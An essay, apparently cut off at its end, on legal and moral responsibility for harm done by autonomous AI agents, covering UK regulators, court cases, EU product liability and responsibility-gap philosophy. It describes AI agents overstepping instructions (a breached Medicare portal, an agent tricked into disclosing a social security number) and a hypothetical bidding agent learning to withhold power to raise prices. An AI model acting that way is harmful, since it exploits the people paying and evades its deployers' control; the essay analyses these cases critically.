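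In 1995 Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, lost 827 million pounds on unauthorised trades and hid the losses in a secret account. Barings was still bound by the trades, even though Leeson had exceeded his instructions. It had put him in a position to make them and let him run the office that checked them, and the other parties to the trades had dealt with Barings. People who hold the deployer view think a bank should be just as responsible when the trader is a program.

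They also argue from incentives. Suppose two companies bid batteries into the same market. One pays engineers to review unusual bids, and the other lets its software bid unsupervised. If the second company could escape a penalty for a manipulative bid because no person chose it, it would save both the engineers' wages and the penalty, and its competitors would have a reason to dismiss their engineers. Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design decision also supports holding the second company responsible, since someone there decided to leave the bids unreviewed.

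Holding the deployer responsible is also practical for victims. A shopper who gets a wrong answer from a retailer's agent knows the retailer's name, but probably not which laboratory trained the model or which contractor set it up. If the retailer must answer for the error first, the shopper makes one claim and the retailer can try to recover the money from its suppliers. The problem of many hands remains, but the retailer, which holds the contracts with those suppliers, has to deal with it instead of the shopper.

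### How British regulators apply it

Four British regulators that work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) took this position in a joint statement on 30 October 2026. They were the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law; the FCA; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which covers data protection; and Ofcom, which covers communications. Their statement concerns personal agents, which make purchases and deal with businesses for individual users. According to Legal 500's summary, the regulators said that existing law applies to these agents and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the deploying organisation's responsibility to comply. They also said businesses should consider how users authorise an agent's actions, who is accountable, and how users obtain redress.

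The CMA's own guidance, published in March 2026 and updated on the day of the joint statement, compares an AI agent to an employee. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law* explains that a business is as responsible for what its agent does as for what its employees do, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. An agent that handles refunds, for example, has to respect customers' statutory rights and any longer return period the retailer has promised. The CMA expects the retailer to review the agent's exchanges with customers regularly and to correct the agent quickly if it goes wrong. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (2026) notes that the CMA's enforcement powers apply to agents' conduct just as they do to people's. The penalty for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of a company's annual global turnover.

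The FCA's board commissioned the Mills Review, published in July 2026, to consider how AI might change retail financial services. The review recommended that the FCA "build and adopt an AI-enabled agentic supervisory model", according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA has since described an agent that will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets, where the regulator's data run to a billion rows a day. Supervision matters for accountability because a duty to answer for failures has little force if nobody notices them. The FCA also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, Legal 500 reports. If whoever deploys an agent answers for it, the FCA would have to answer for its own agent too, for instance if the agent wrongly flagged a small broker for market abuse.

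Jonathan Hall, an outgoing external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave an economist's version of the argument in *Principals and Agents*, a speech on 11 November 2026. He accepted that AI agents might bring a "new age of delegation", but argued that neither delegation nor "principal-agent misalignment", in which the delegate's aims differ from the principal's, was new. For instance, a fund manager who earns a bonus in good years and loses nothing in bad ones has a reason to take more risk than the investors want, and firms respond with position limits, independent risk staff and delayed bonuses. Legal 500 reports that Hall did not call for new regulation and stressed governance, transparency and compliance with the existing rules.

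Hall did not think the risks were small. He warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning the ease with which investors can buy and sell, as Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported. In a speech two years earlier he had told the industry who would answer for such failures. Heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*

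The comparison with human delegates is weaker on punishment. Leeson went to prison, and a fund manager can lose a bonus or a career, but software has nothing comparable to lose, so it matters more that the deployer can feel the penalty.

Hall's colleagues at the Bank were less satisfied with the existing rules. In June 2026, after years in which the Bank had called the rules sufficient, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said that they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. In April the DRCF had described autonomous systems as blurring liability, consent and user control, MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reported. A later DRCF report found that it was harder to work out who was responsible when several agents were involved, and some of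 those it consulted wanted traceable logs of what agents do, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026).

These doubts are compatible with the October statement. Suppose a shopper's agent orders the wrong boiler after an exchange with a retailer's agent. The retailer and the company that offers the shopping agent clearly both have to comply with consumer law, but without a log it may be impossible to tell which agent introduced the mistake. It is also somewhat unclear who deployed the shopping agent, since the company put it on the market and the shopper used it for this purchase. The regulators direct their statement at businesses, which is sensible because the shopper has much less control over the agent and much less money.

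### What courts have done with software's promises and trades

There have been few public rulings on agents, and the best known concerns a small sum. In November 2022, a man in British Columbia asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. Contrary to the airline's policy, the chatbot told him that he could pay the full price and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused his claim. D'Souza (2026), in *Principals*, recounts how the airline argued before a tribunal that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called this "remarkable" and ordered the airline to pay.

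In February 2024, the tribunal awarded about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The decision gives the deployer view limited support, because rulings from this small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts and the chatbot had only given information, without buying, selling or moving anything.

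A dispute in Singapore involved software that did trade, and much more money. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to quote prices on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side left the exchange short of orders. B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had set for such an emergency and sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin a unit when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. The buyers were customers whose positions Quoine's software was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

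Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so in 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal examined what the programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the price to exploit somebody else's mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing the trades.

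This method works well for fixed rules. The judges could examine the programmer's reasons because he had chosen the figure of 10 himself. If B2C2's program had learned its prices instead, no programmer would have had reasons for them. The court could still have asked what B2C2 knew about the program's general behaviour, but that question is vaguer and its answer is harder to predict.

### Vicarious liability

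Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. An English court asks whether the wrongdoer was an employee, or in a position much like one, and whether the wrong was closely connected with the work the employer assigned. Some employers have avoided liability because the connection was not close enough. In 2014 an internal auditor with a grudge against the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business.

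An AI agent that exceeds its instructions may well still be pursuing its deployer's aim. The home battery that emptied its reserve by seven every night was pursuing the aim its owner had set, a lower bill, in a way the owner did not want. That resembles the conduct of an overzealous employee more than a vengeful one. If courts treated agents as employees, deployers would find it hard to argue that such conduct was unconnected with the task.

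Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another has committed. Software is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong, so a court has to find another basis for holding the deployer liable. It can treat the agent as a tool, so that the agent's acts count as the deployer's own, or it can ask whether the deployer was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent. The second approach depends on the deployer's fault, which vicarious liability does not require. A deployer that had tested its agent well and watched it closely might owe nothing, although an equally careful employer would have to pay if an employee had done the same harm.

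The CMA's comparison with employees avoids this difficulty because consumer law places duties directly on the business. But the comparison doesn't automatically help someone who was never a customer, such as a rival trader or a pedestrian.

### Senior managers and systems they cannot inspect

British financial law also applies to individuals. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, a firm must assign responsibility for each important area to a named senior manager. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only after showing that the manager failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken. The manager therefore does not have to understand every decision an algorithm makes, but does need evidence of reasonable effort, such as tests, limits, staff reports and a record of what the manager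 did in response.

Many firms buy the systems their managers must answer for, and most firms in the UK survey relied on vendors' assurances for their most important systems. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA holds that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether a system is built in-house or supplied by someone else. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, including under stress. A firm may reasonably object to answering for a model whose training data or internal workings it cannot see.

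A case from 2018 suggests how regulators would respond. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform built by a sister company, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not made sure the bank obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The platform was not an AI agent, but the regulator penalised a manager over another company's work, specifically for how he had supervised the supplier, which he could control.

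A deployer can test a bought agent on its own cases, restrict what the agent may access, and decline to use it. These checks can go out of date when the supplier changes the product. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that is happy for an agent to check order status but would want to separately assess a feature that lets it request refunds. If the contract gives the supplier a general right to update its service, the supplier might add the refund feature before the retailer has assessed it. The article recommends that contracts define what the agent may do at the start and how the parties will approve changes.

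Contracts also determine who bears the cost. Suppose a retailer pays £50,000 a year for a refund agent, and a faulty update from the supplier leads the agent to refuse £2 million in valid refunds. The retailer must pay its customers. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees, the retailer recovers £50,000 and bears the rest, although the supplier made the error. A very large retailer could negotiate a higher limit, but most would have to accept the supplier's terms. The objection is therefore a sound complaint about how companies share the loss, but a less convincing reason to leave the customers unpaid, since the retailer could have caught the error by reading a sample of refusals.

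### The defence that California removed

California has legislated against the argument that Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have harmed the plaintiff may not plead as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute does not create a new right to compensation or make anybody automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to establish a claim under ordinary law, which often means proving carelessness, and the defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. Suppose a delivery company's routing agent sends a van down a closed road and the van damages a parked car. The company cannot defend itself merely by saying that the agent chose the route, but it can argue that the closure was ten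 minutes old and that no competent dispatcher would have known about it.

The autonomy argument is most likely to return in disputes over foreseeability. A developer might accept that its agent's autonomy is no defence, but argue that it could not have foreseen this particular act because the agent worked out the plan by itself. Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which should limit this argument. The statute may matter less than how broadly courts describe the kind of harm, for example as "a trading loss" or as "a loss from two programs reacting to each other".

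AB 316 also names those who develop or modify a system, so a plaintiff can sue the supplier as well as the deployer, and the court can divide responsibility between them.

### Europe's rules on defective products

The European Union goes further towards holding the developer liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and for the first time expressly counts software as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

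A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product left its control. The revised directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing updates that the manufacturer still controls. A company that sells a learning thermostat would therefore struggle to escape liability by blaming what the device learned in a customer's house.

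The directive also helps claimants who lack information. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

These rules suit physical harm much better than financial harm. They cover death, injury, damage to property other than property used only for business, and the loss of personal data files. If faulty software makes a home battery catch fire, the owner can claim for damage to the house. If the same software sells electricity at the wrong hour and the owner loses 300 euros, the directive does not cover the loss because it is purely economic. A pension fund whose execution algorithm sells too cheaply cannot claim under the directive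 either.

The directive also makes the manufacturer liable first, and a deployer mainly when it has substantially modified or imported the product. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including against deployers. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's failure to meet a duty of care had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. Claims for financial loss therefore still depend mostly on the contract and each member state's law.

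### Deployers that cannot pay

All these rules assume that the responsible party can pay for the harm. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, for an expected harm of $1 million a year. A company worth $10 billion would bear all of that, so it would spend $400,000 a year on a safeguard that removed the risk. A company worth $10 million can lose only $10 million before going bankrupt. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the same safeguard would cost it four times what it saved, even though society would benefit from the purchase.

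*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, analyses defendants too poor for a court judgment to affect them. Larger fines do not deter a company that already stands to lose everything. Fines set as a share of turnover have a related weakness. The CMA's maximum of 10% would be 500,000 pounds for a business with a turnover of 5 million, however much harm its agent had done. The problem is especially relevant to software agents because a very small company can rent a capable model and give it access to large markets. Before such tools existed, a company usually needed ships, factories or a large staff to cause 100 million dollars of harm, so it had something to lose.

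One reply is to make insurance compulsory, as many countries do for drivers. If our small company had to insure against the full 100 million, a fair premium without the safeguard would be about 1 million a year, ignoring the insurer's costs. With the safeguard, the premium would fall almost to nothing, and the company would buy the safeguard to save the difference.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place. Otherwise it must charge careful and careless companies the same, which gives them no financial reason to be careful. Insurers have long records of car accidents but few of harm done by agents, and a software update can change the risk overnight. Some have responded by withdrawing cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.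 If nobody would sell the insurance, a law requiring it would amount to a ban, at least for small companies. That might be right for an agent that could do 100 million dollars of damage, but it would be a heavy burden on a shop that uses one to answer emails.

The other reply is to make developers share the liability. The developers of the most capable models are often much richer than their customers, and a safeguard built into a model protects everyone who deploys it. A developer that had to pay for disasters its customers caused would also have a reason to check who those customers were, or to require proof of insurance before allowing an agent to trade. Yet developers often know little about how a particular customer uses their model. Full liability for every use might lead them to refuse useful work as well as reckless work, and a small developer can go bankrupt as easily as a small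 deployer.

Under both replies, the deployer no longer answers alone, but some person or company still must. D'Souza, who founded an AI company, proposes instead that AI systems become principals able to take responsibility. The arithmetic above poses a serious difficulty for that proposal. An AI system with its own legal identity and 10,000 dollars in its account would be even less able to pay damages than the small company, and the people who profited from it might escape liability.

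### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The first public cases over agents that exceeded their instructions include a suit by California against OpenAI, a criminal investigation in Arizona, and a hearing in Australia over a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The suit makes allegations and the investigation may not lead to charges, so neither establishes that anyone is liable. The three proceedings test the view that deployers answer for their agents in different ways.

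A hearing can provide information and debate, the first two of Schillemans's phases. Judgment depends on whether the body holding the hearing, or another body, can impose a consequence. Even without compensation, a full explanation may be valuable to people whose health records are at stake, because it tells them what to protect.

In a civil suit, the central question is likely to be what the company should have foreseen and prevented. If AB 316 covers the harm, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that its agent acted autonomously, though it can contest causation and foreseeability. Responsibility would also depend on who was directing the agent. If OpenAI was running it, OpenAI would be both developer and deployer, with no vendor to blame. If a customer was running it, a court might have to divide responsibility between the customer, which gave the instructions, and OpenAI, which built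 an agent able to exceed them.

Criminal law is the hardest area of law to reconcile with this view. Offences of unauthorised computer access generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and American courts usually attribute a crime to a company through the state of mind of someone who worked for it. A prosecutor could look for an employee who knew what the agent was doing and let it continue, or for an offence that requires only recklessness. If neither exists, the company might have to pay for all the harm its agent did even though nobody who worked there had committed a crime.

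## The view that autonomy leaves harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed

Some philosophers think that when an autonomous agent does serious harm, even a thorough investigation may find nobody who deserves moral blame, just as it may find nobody guilty of a crime. If such responsibility gaps exist, a rule that always holds the deployer to account will sometimes condemn people who did nothing wrong.

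### Matthias's argument

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do and so accepts responsibility for the results, while the manufacturer is responsible for anything the manual rules out. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

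No manual can reliably describe how a machine that keeps learning will behave. Matthias gives the example of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, controlled by software that uses reinforcement learning. If the 34th floor hosts a conference for a week, the software should learn to leave idle lifts there, then unlearn this afterward. Because it learns by trial and error, the manufacturer cannot remove every error without also removing the learning. Suppose a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which costs her company a great deal. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this.

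The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. When a machine goes on learning in use, neither its maker nor its user can predict or control its particular acts.
3. The machine itself is not a fit target for blame.
4. Some of the harm that such machines do therefore has nobody to blame.

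Matthias largely took the third premise for granted. He thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, because fixed programs could not handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis. He called for changes in morality and law but did not say what they should be.

### Sparrow's weapon

Sparrow (2007) gave the third premise a proper defence in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so deliberately, with full knowledge of the situation and for reasons of its own. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considered three candidates to bear responsibility in the pilot's place.

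The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets. More fundamentally, they built it to make choices they could not predict, and Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out, just as an officer who fires long-range artillery does. But artillery does not choose its targets, and Sparrow thought it unfair to hold officers responsible for choices they did not control. The aircraft itself could be held responsible only if people could punish it, and punishment requires suffering. An army could dock its wages or destroy it, but a victim's family would hardly accept either as punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move people to pity.

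Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear responsibility themselves. He concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. Human Rights Watch (2015) found a similar difficulty in criminal law. A programmer may neither intend nor foresee the crime, and a commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime only if the commander knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it.

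Sparrow's conclusion does not apply easily to markets. It rests on what armies owe to the people they kill, whereas a rise in the price of electricity does not always require someone to blame. He was also writing about future machines with something like beliefs and values. He accepted that a weapon that is merely unpredictable may be comparable to artillery, in which case the officer who orders its use remains responsible. Today's trading and bidding software is much closer to artillery than to the machines he had in mind.

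### A battery that learns to withhold power

A hypothetical company has batteries that can sell 100 MWh in an evening hour, earning 8,000 euros at the usual price of 80 euros per MWh. Its bidding software learns by reinforcement learning, with revenue as the reward. One evening, while trying out different bids, the software prices 30 MWh too high to sell. The shortage pushes the market price to 150 euros, so the other 70 MWh earn 10,500 euros. The software learns to do this regularly. If buyers in that market need 1,000 MWh whatever the price, they pay 70,000 euros more for the hour, while the company earns an extra 2,500.

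Nobody ordered this or could have predicted the bid for a particular evening, but people who know electricity markets could have predicted the general strategy, because human traders have used it. In June 2000 the American company Reliant kept power plants idle to raise prices in California, and it later settled with the federal regulator for 13.8 million dollars. A developer who rewards a large seller for revenue alone, and never tests whether it withholds power, has overlooked a known danger.

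Whether anyone can fairly be blamed therefore depends largely on what a person must foresee. Matthias considered that a manufacturer might know, for instance, that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He dismissed such knowledge in a footnote because it does not guarantee that a machine will be free of errors. Yet people often blame someone who understood a risk only in general. A driver who speeds past a school cannot know which child will step into the road, but still deserves blame for hitting one.

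The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputed the claim about control in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argued that commanders, because they are in command, can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, even though they do not select its targets. The battery company similarly decides whether its software bids and within what limits. This argument establishes control but not foresight, so it does not show that the company deserves blame for harm that nobody could have anticipated.

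Suppose, then, that the company was careful. It tested for withholding, capped the software's prices and had an engineer review the bids every Friday. On a Tuesday the software finds a way to raise prices that no economist or regulator has ever described. Matthias seems to be right that nobody deserves blame for the losses between Tuesday and Friday. If the engineer notices on Friday and the company lets the software continue, the company is to blame for the later losses. The gap in responsibility lasts only as long as a careful company needs to notice the problem, although that could be a long time if its engineers cannot work out what the software is doing. Once the method is public, other companies can no longer claim that it was unforeseeable.

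### Many hands

Harm can also lack an obvious culprit when the machine involved does not learn. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), writing about government decisions that pass through many offices. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, the manufacturer had removed physical safeguards found in earlier models, and operators had grown used to uninformative error messages.

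A battery can fail in the same way. Suppose a company has promised to keep 20 MWh in reserve for emergencies. One supplier's sensor reads the charge as 4 MWh higher than it is. Another supplier's software ignores wear, which has reduced the available energy by another 4 MWh. The company used to keep an extra 10 MWh as a safety margin but cut it to 5 MWh after years without trouble. During an emergency the battery falls 3 MWh short and part of a town loses power. The 10 MWh margin would have covered both errors, and even the 5 MWh margin would have covered one of them. The two suppliers and the company can each truthfully say that the power would have stayed on if either of the others had done better.

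Here every contributor can be identified, and each made a minor mistake that somebody could have found. The knowledge needed to prevent the blackout existed, but no one person had all of it. This problem is easier to fix than the one Matthias describes, because a company can make someone responsible for checking the whole system, much as British banks must make named senior managers responsible for areas of their business. Anyone who takes that job and does it badly deserves more than mild blame.

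Thompson argued that officials should be judged by what they personally did and could have known, however many of them were involved. He opposed both placing all the responsibility on the person at the top and spreading it over the whole organisation. On this approach, each contributor to the blackout would deserve some blame. The total blame may still seem small to someone whose home lost its heating, but the size of a loss is a poor measure of how badly anyone behaved.

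### Software that fears nothing

Blame is also useful because people who expect it tend to be more careful. Rees Davies and Perriment (2026), two lawyers at the firm Carey Olsen, argue that regulation depends on this and that autonomous agents undermine it. They describe an employee at a payments company checking a new customer whose paperwork is in order but whose answers do not quite match it. No rule requires the employee to stop, but they do, because a mistake could hurt the business, the customer and the employee's own career. An agent has "no fear of bankruptcy or prison", so any restraint it shows has to come from instructions and limits that somebody set in advance.

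Proponents of this view cite *Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026 in which researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts and control of computers. One agent refused to reveal a social security number but disclosed it when a researcher asked the agent to forward the email containing the number. An employee worried about the consequences would probably have recognised that both requests would reveal the number. The researchers were trying to cause failures and had given the agents unrestricted access, so the study does not show how often this would happen in a bank.

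Adding a large enough penalty to learning software's reward can still change what it does. Our battery bidder gains 2,500 euros each time it withholds power, so it would learn to stop if it were fined 5,000 euros every time. If regulators catch only one case in ten, and the software's training reflects this, the expected fine is 500 euros and withholding is still profitable. The fine would have to exceed 25,000 euros to make it unprofitable. A human trader could do the same calculation but might also be deterred by fear of prison or shame at raising people's bills, which the software's calculation doesn't include.

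An agent's lack of fear is not as new a problem as it sounds. The law already keeps lorries' brakes in order by threatening the haulage company. Rees Davies and Perriment themselves say that agents have no legal status separate from those who develop, deploy or control them, and those people still have plenty to lose. Their fear can make a company test its agent and restrict what it may do. It cannot easily replace an employee's hesitation over a case that nobody planned for, because there may be nobody watching at that moment who has anything to lose.

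Some designers want agents to have something to lose. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a blockchain foundation, proposes a system in which agents that break the rules forfeit a financial stake. The foundation has an interest in promoting the scheme, which would use its own digital token. The threat of losing the stake would deter the person or company that put it up, rather than the agent.

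### Critics who deny the gap or see no harm in it

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies this view most directly. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as two cases. If investigators can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fit target for blame, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit and there is still no gap. Tigard regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology, and suggests that it may even be proper to attribute some kinds of responsibility to some machines.

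On this view, the buyers who overpaid between Tuesday and Friday suffered a loss but were not wronged, like people whose house was struck by lightning. The comparison is right about blame, but it is less satisfying as a reason to stop worrying, because the buyers' loss, unlike a lightning strike, resulted from the battery company's choice to run software for profit when its mistakes harm other people.

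Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, come closer to that worry. They too hold that there are no responsibility gaps, since a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine. They think the real problem is control, and that developers should build machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable. For the battery company, the question becomes whether anyone should have let the software experiment in a live market, rather than who is to blame for Tuesday's bid.

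Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks "we need not be too concerned about them". Champagne describes and attacks this position in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025). Königs mainly argues that a gap can plausibly occur only if nobody was careless or malicious. A negligent manufacturer remains blameworthy however autonomous its product is, so manufacturers still have a reason to take care. Champagne replies that responsibility is good by definition, so its absence must be bad, and that nobody can take precautions against a truly autonomous machine.

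Champagne's reply depends on a very strong sense of autonomy, close to free will, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet built a robot of that kind. The battery company can test its software, cap its prices and switch it off, so Königs has the stronger argument for agents like this one.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended a related position by pointing out that bridges sometimes collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution, and that society accepts this if the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers have established standards of care for bridges and not for learning software. They also warn against letting experts alone decide what counts as reasonable. Courts in medical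 cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions, partly because a profession may judge its own members too kindly. This is also a serious difficulty for the careful battery company, whose claim to have been careful means little until someone outside the industry has said how much testing is enough.

### Four gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the dispute mistakenly treats responsibility as one thing. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, shown here with examples from electricity.

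| Gap | What is missing | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | The careful company's software invents a new way to raise prices | Someone who understands the system's limits and knows they may have to answer for it |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain their own part | The engineer cannot tell a colleague why the software withheld power | Training, and systems that the people who use them can understand |
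| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decision | A state-owned network cuts off a district on a contractor's software's advice and cannot say why | Officials who understand the software, and do not leave this to the contractor |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job | The developer thinks only about revenue | Professional duties, with the time and motivation to fulfil them |

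These distinctions explain why technical fixes often disappoint. Software that explains its bids would help the engineer, but an explanation after the event does not mean that anyone could have foreseen the harm. A manager who releases a system knowing that it is unpredictable may deserve blame even if nobody can ever explain its decisions, because not knowing exactly what it would do is then a weak excuse.

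The remedies can also be hard to carry out. Giving one person the necessary knowledge may be impossible for a very complicated system, and a company might appoint somebody mainly to take the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to avoid such scapegoating, so they require the person to have both the title and the capacity to do the job.

### Gaps worth having

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option breaches a real duty to somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may choose as well as anyone could and still feel guilty for years. People can pretend that such a choice is easy, make it and live with the result, or hand it to somebody else. Handing it to another person only moves the burden, but a machine would feel nothing. If no human is responsible for the outcome, someone has been spared suffering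 that did no good.

The operator of a power network might face a choice of this kind if it had to cut off one of two districts to prevent a wider blackout, and people in both depended on medical equipment at home. Software could make the choice, so no engineer would have to remember making it. But somebody would still have to decide beforehand what the software should take into account. Danaher acknowledges that some designs increase the burden of choice, and claims only that delegation is sometimes worthwhile. His argument does not excuse the battery bidder, because raising prices for profit involves no conflict between duties.

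### What strict liability settles

Matthias discussed moral and legal responsibility together, and concluded that makers and users could be neither blamed nor held liable for what they could not predict. The conclusion about liability does not follow, because under strict liability a person must pay for harm even if they took every precaution. In England, someone who keeps a tiger must generally pay if it escapes and injures a neighbour, however good the fence was. The keeper must pay because they chose to have a tiger, and this liability is not a judgement on their character.

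A legislature could treat learning software in the same way. The battery company would then owe the buyers their 70,000 euros for the Tuesday evening, whether or not anyone could prove that it could have foreseen the new strategy. Danaher reports that a European Commission study of driverless vehicles listed a compensation gap separately from the gap in blame. Strict liability would close the compensation gap as long as the company could pay. The legislature would have to write a new rule, because Europe's product liability rules do not cover purely financial losses.

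The gap in culpability remains because paying for harm does not make a careful company guilty. This seems harmless if the company really was careful. The danger is that angry customers, or managers who want the matter closed, will still want someone punished and will blame the engineer who reviewed the bids.

The gaps in explanation and in active responsibility also remain, and they matter more. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that liability does not address risky conduct that happens to cause no provable harm, and that a rich company may simply pay. Our battery company could pay the buyers their 70,000 euros without finding out why its software withheld the power. The supplier could then sell the same software to another company.

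## The view that a person must keep the important decisions

Even under strict liability, compensation comes after the harm. Some people want to prevent more of the harm by having a person make any decision with serious consequences, while software advises and does routine work.

Suppose a signal controller could shorten journeys on a main road by making people wait longer at a crossing outside a primary school. Software can estimate how many minutes drivers would gain and pedestrians would lose, but whether the gain justifies the wait depends on the city's priorities, which can't be determined from traffic data. A councillor can explain her choice to parents at a public meeting, change her mind after hearing them, and lose her seat if they remain unconvinced. Neither the software nor the unelected engineer who adjusted it is accountable to voters in this way.

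This argument applies even if software predicts traffic with fewer mistakes than people do, because somebody with the power to change the decision would still owe the parents an answer. It is strongest where public interests conflict. It has little force for choosing which of two identical batteries to discharge first, because nobody needs a justification for that.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, add an argument from safety. They examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and security, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. Their reasoning is clearest for security. As long as developers decide what code an agent can run, they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may find a way to contact them that the developers never considered. Mitchell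 and colleagues call an agent "fully autonomous" if it can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. They oppose building any such agent and prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

The paper bases its proposal on existing research and product descriptions, and does not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. The proposal also rules out less than the paper's title suggests. The battery software that learned to withhold power would not count as fully autonomous, because it only chose prices and never wrote code. The paper also cites a Cold War false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. That is a good argument for human checks, but those people had a second source of information, which someone approving an agent's request often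 lacks.

### Advice for cities and banks

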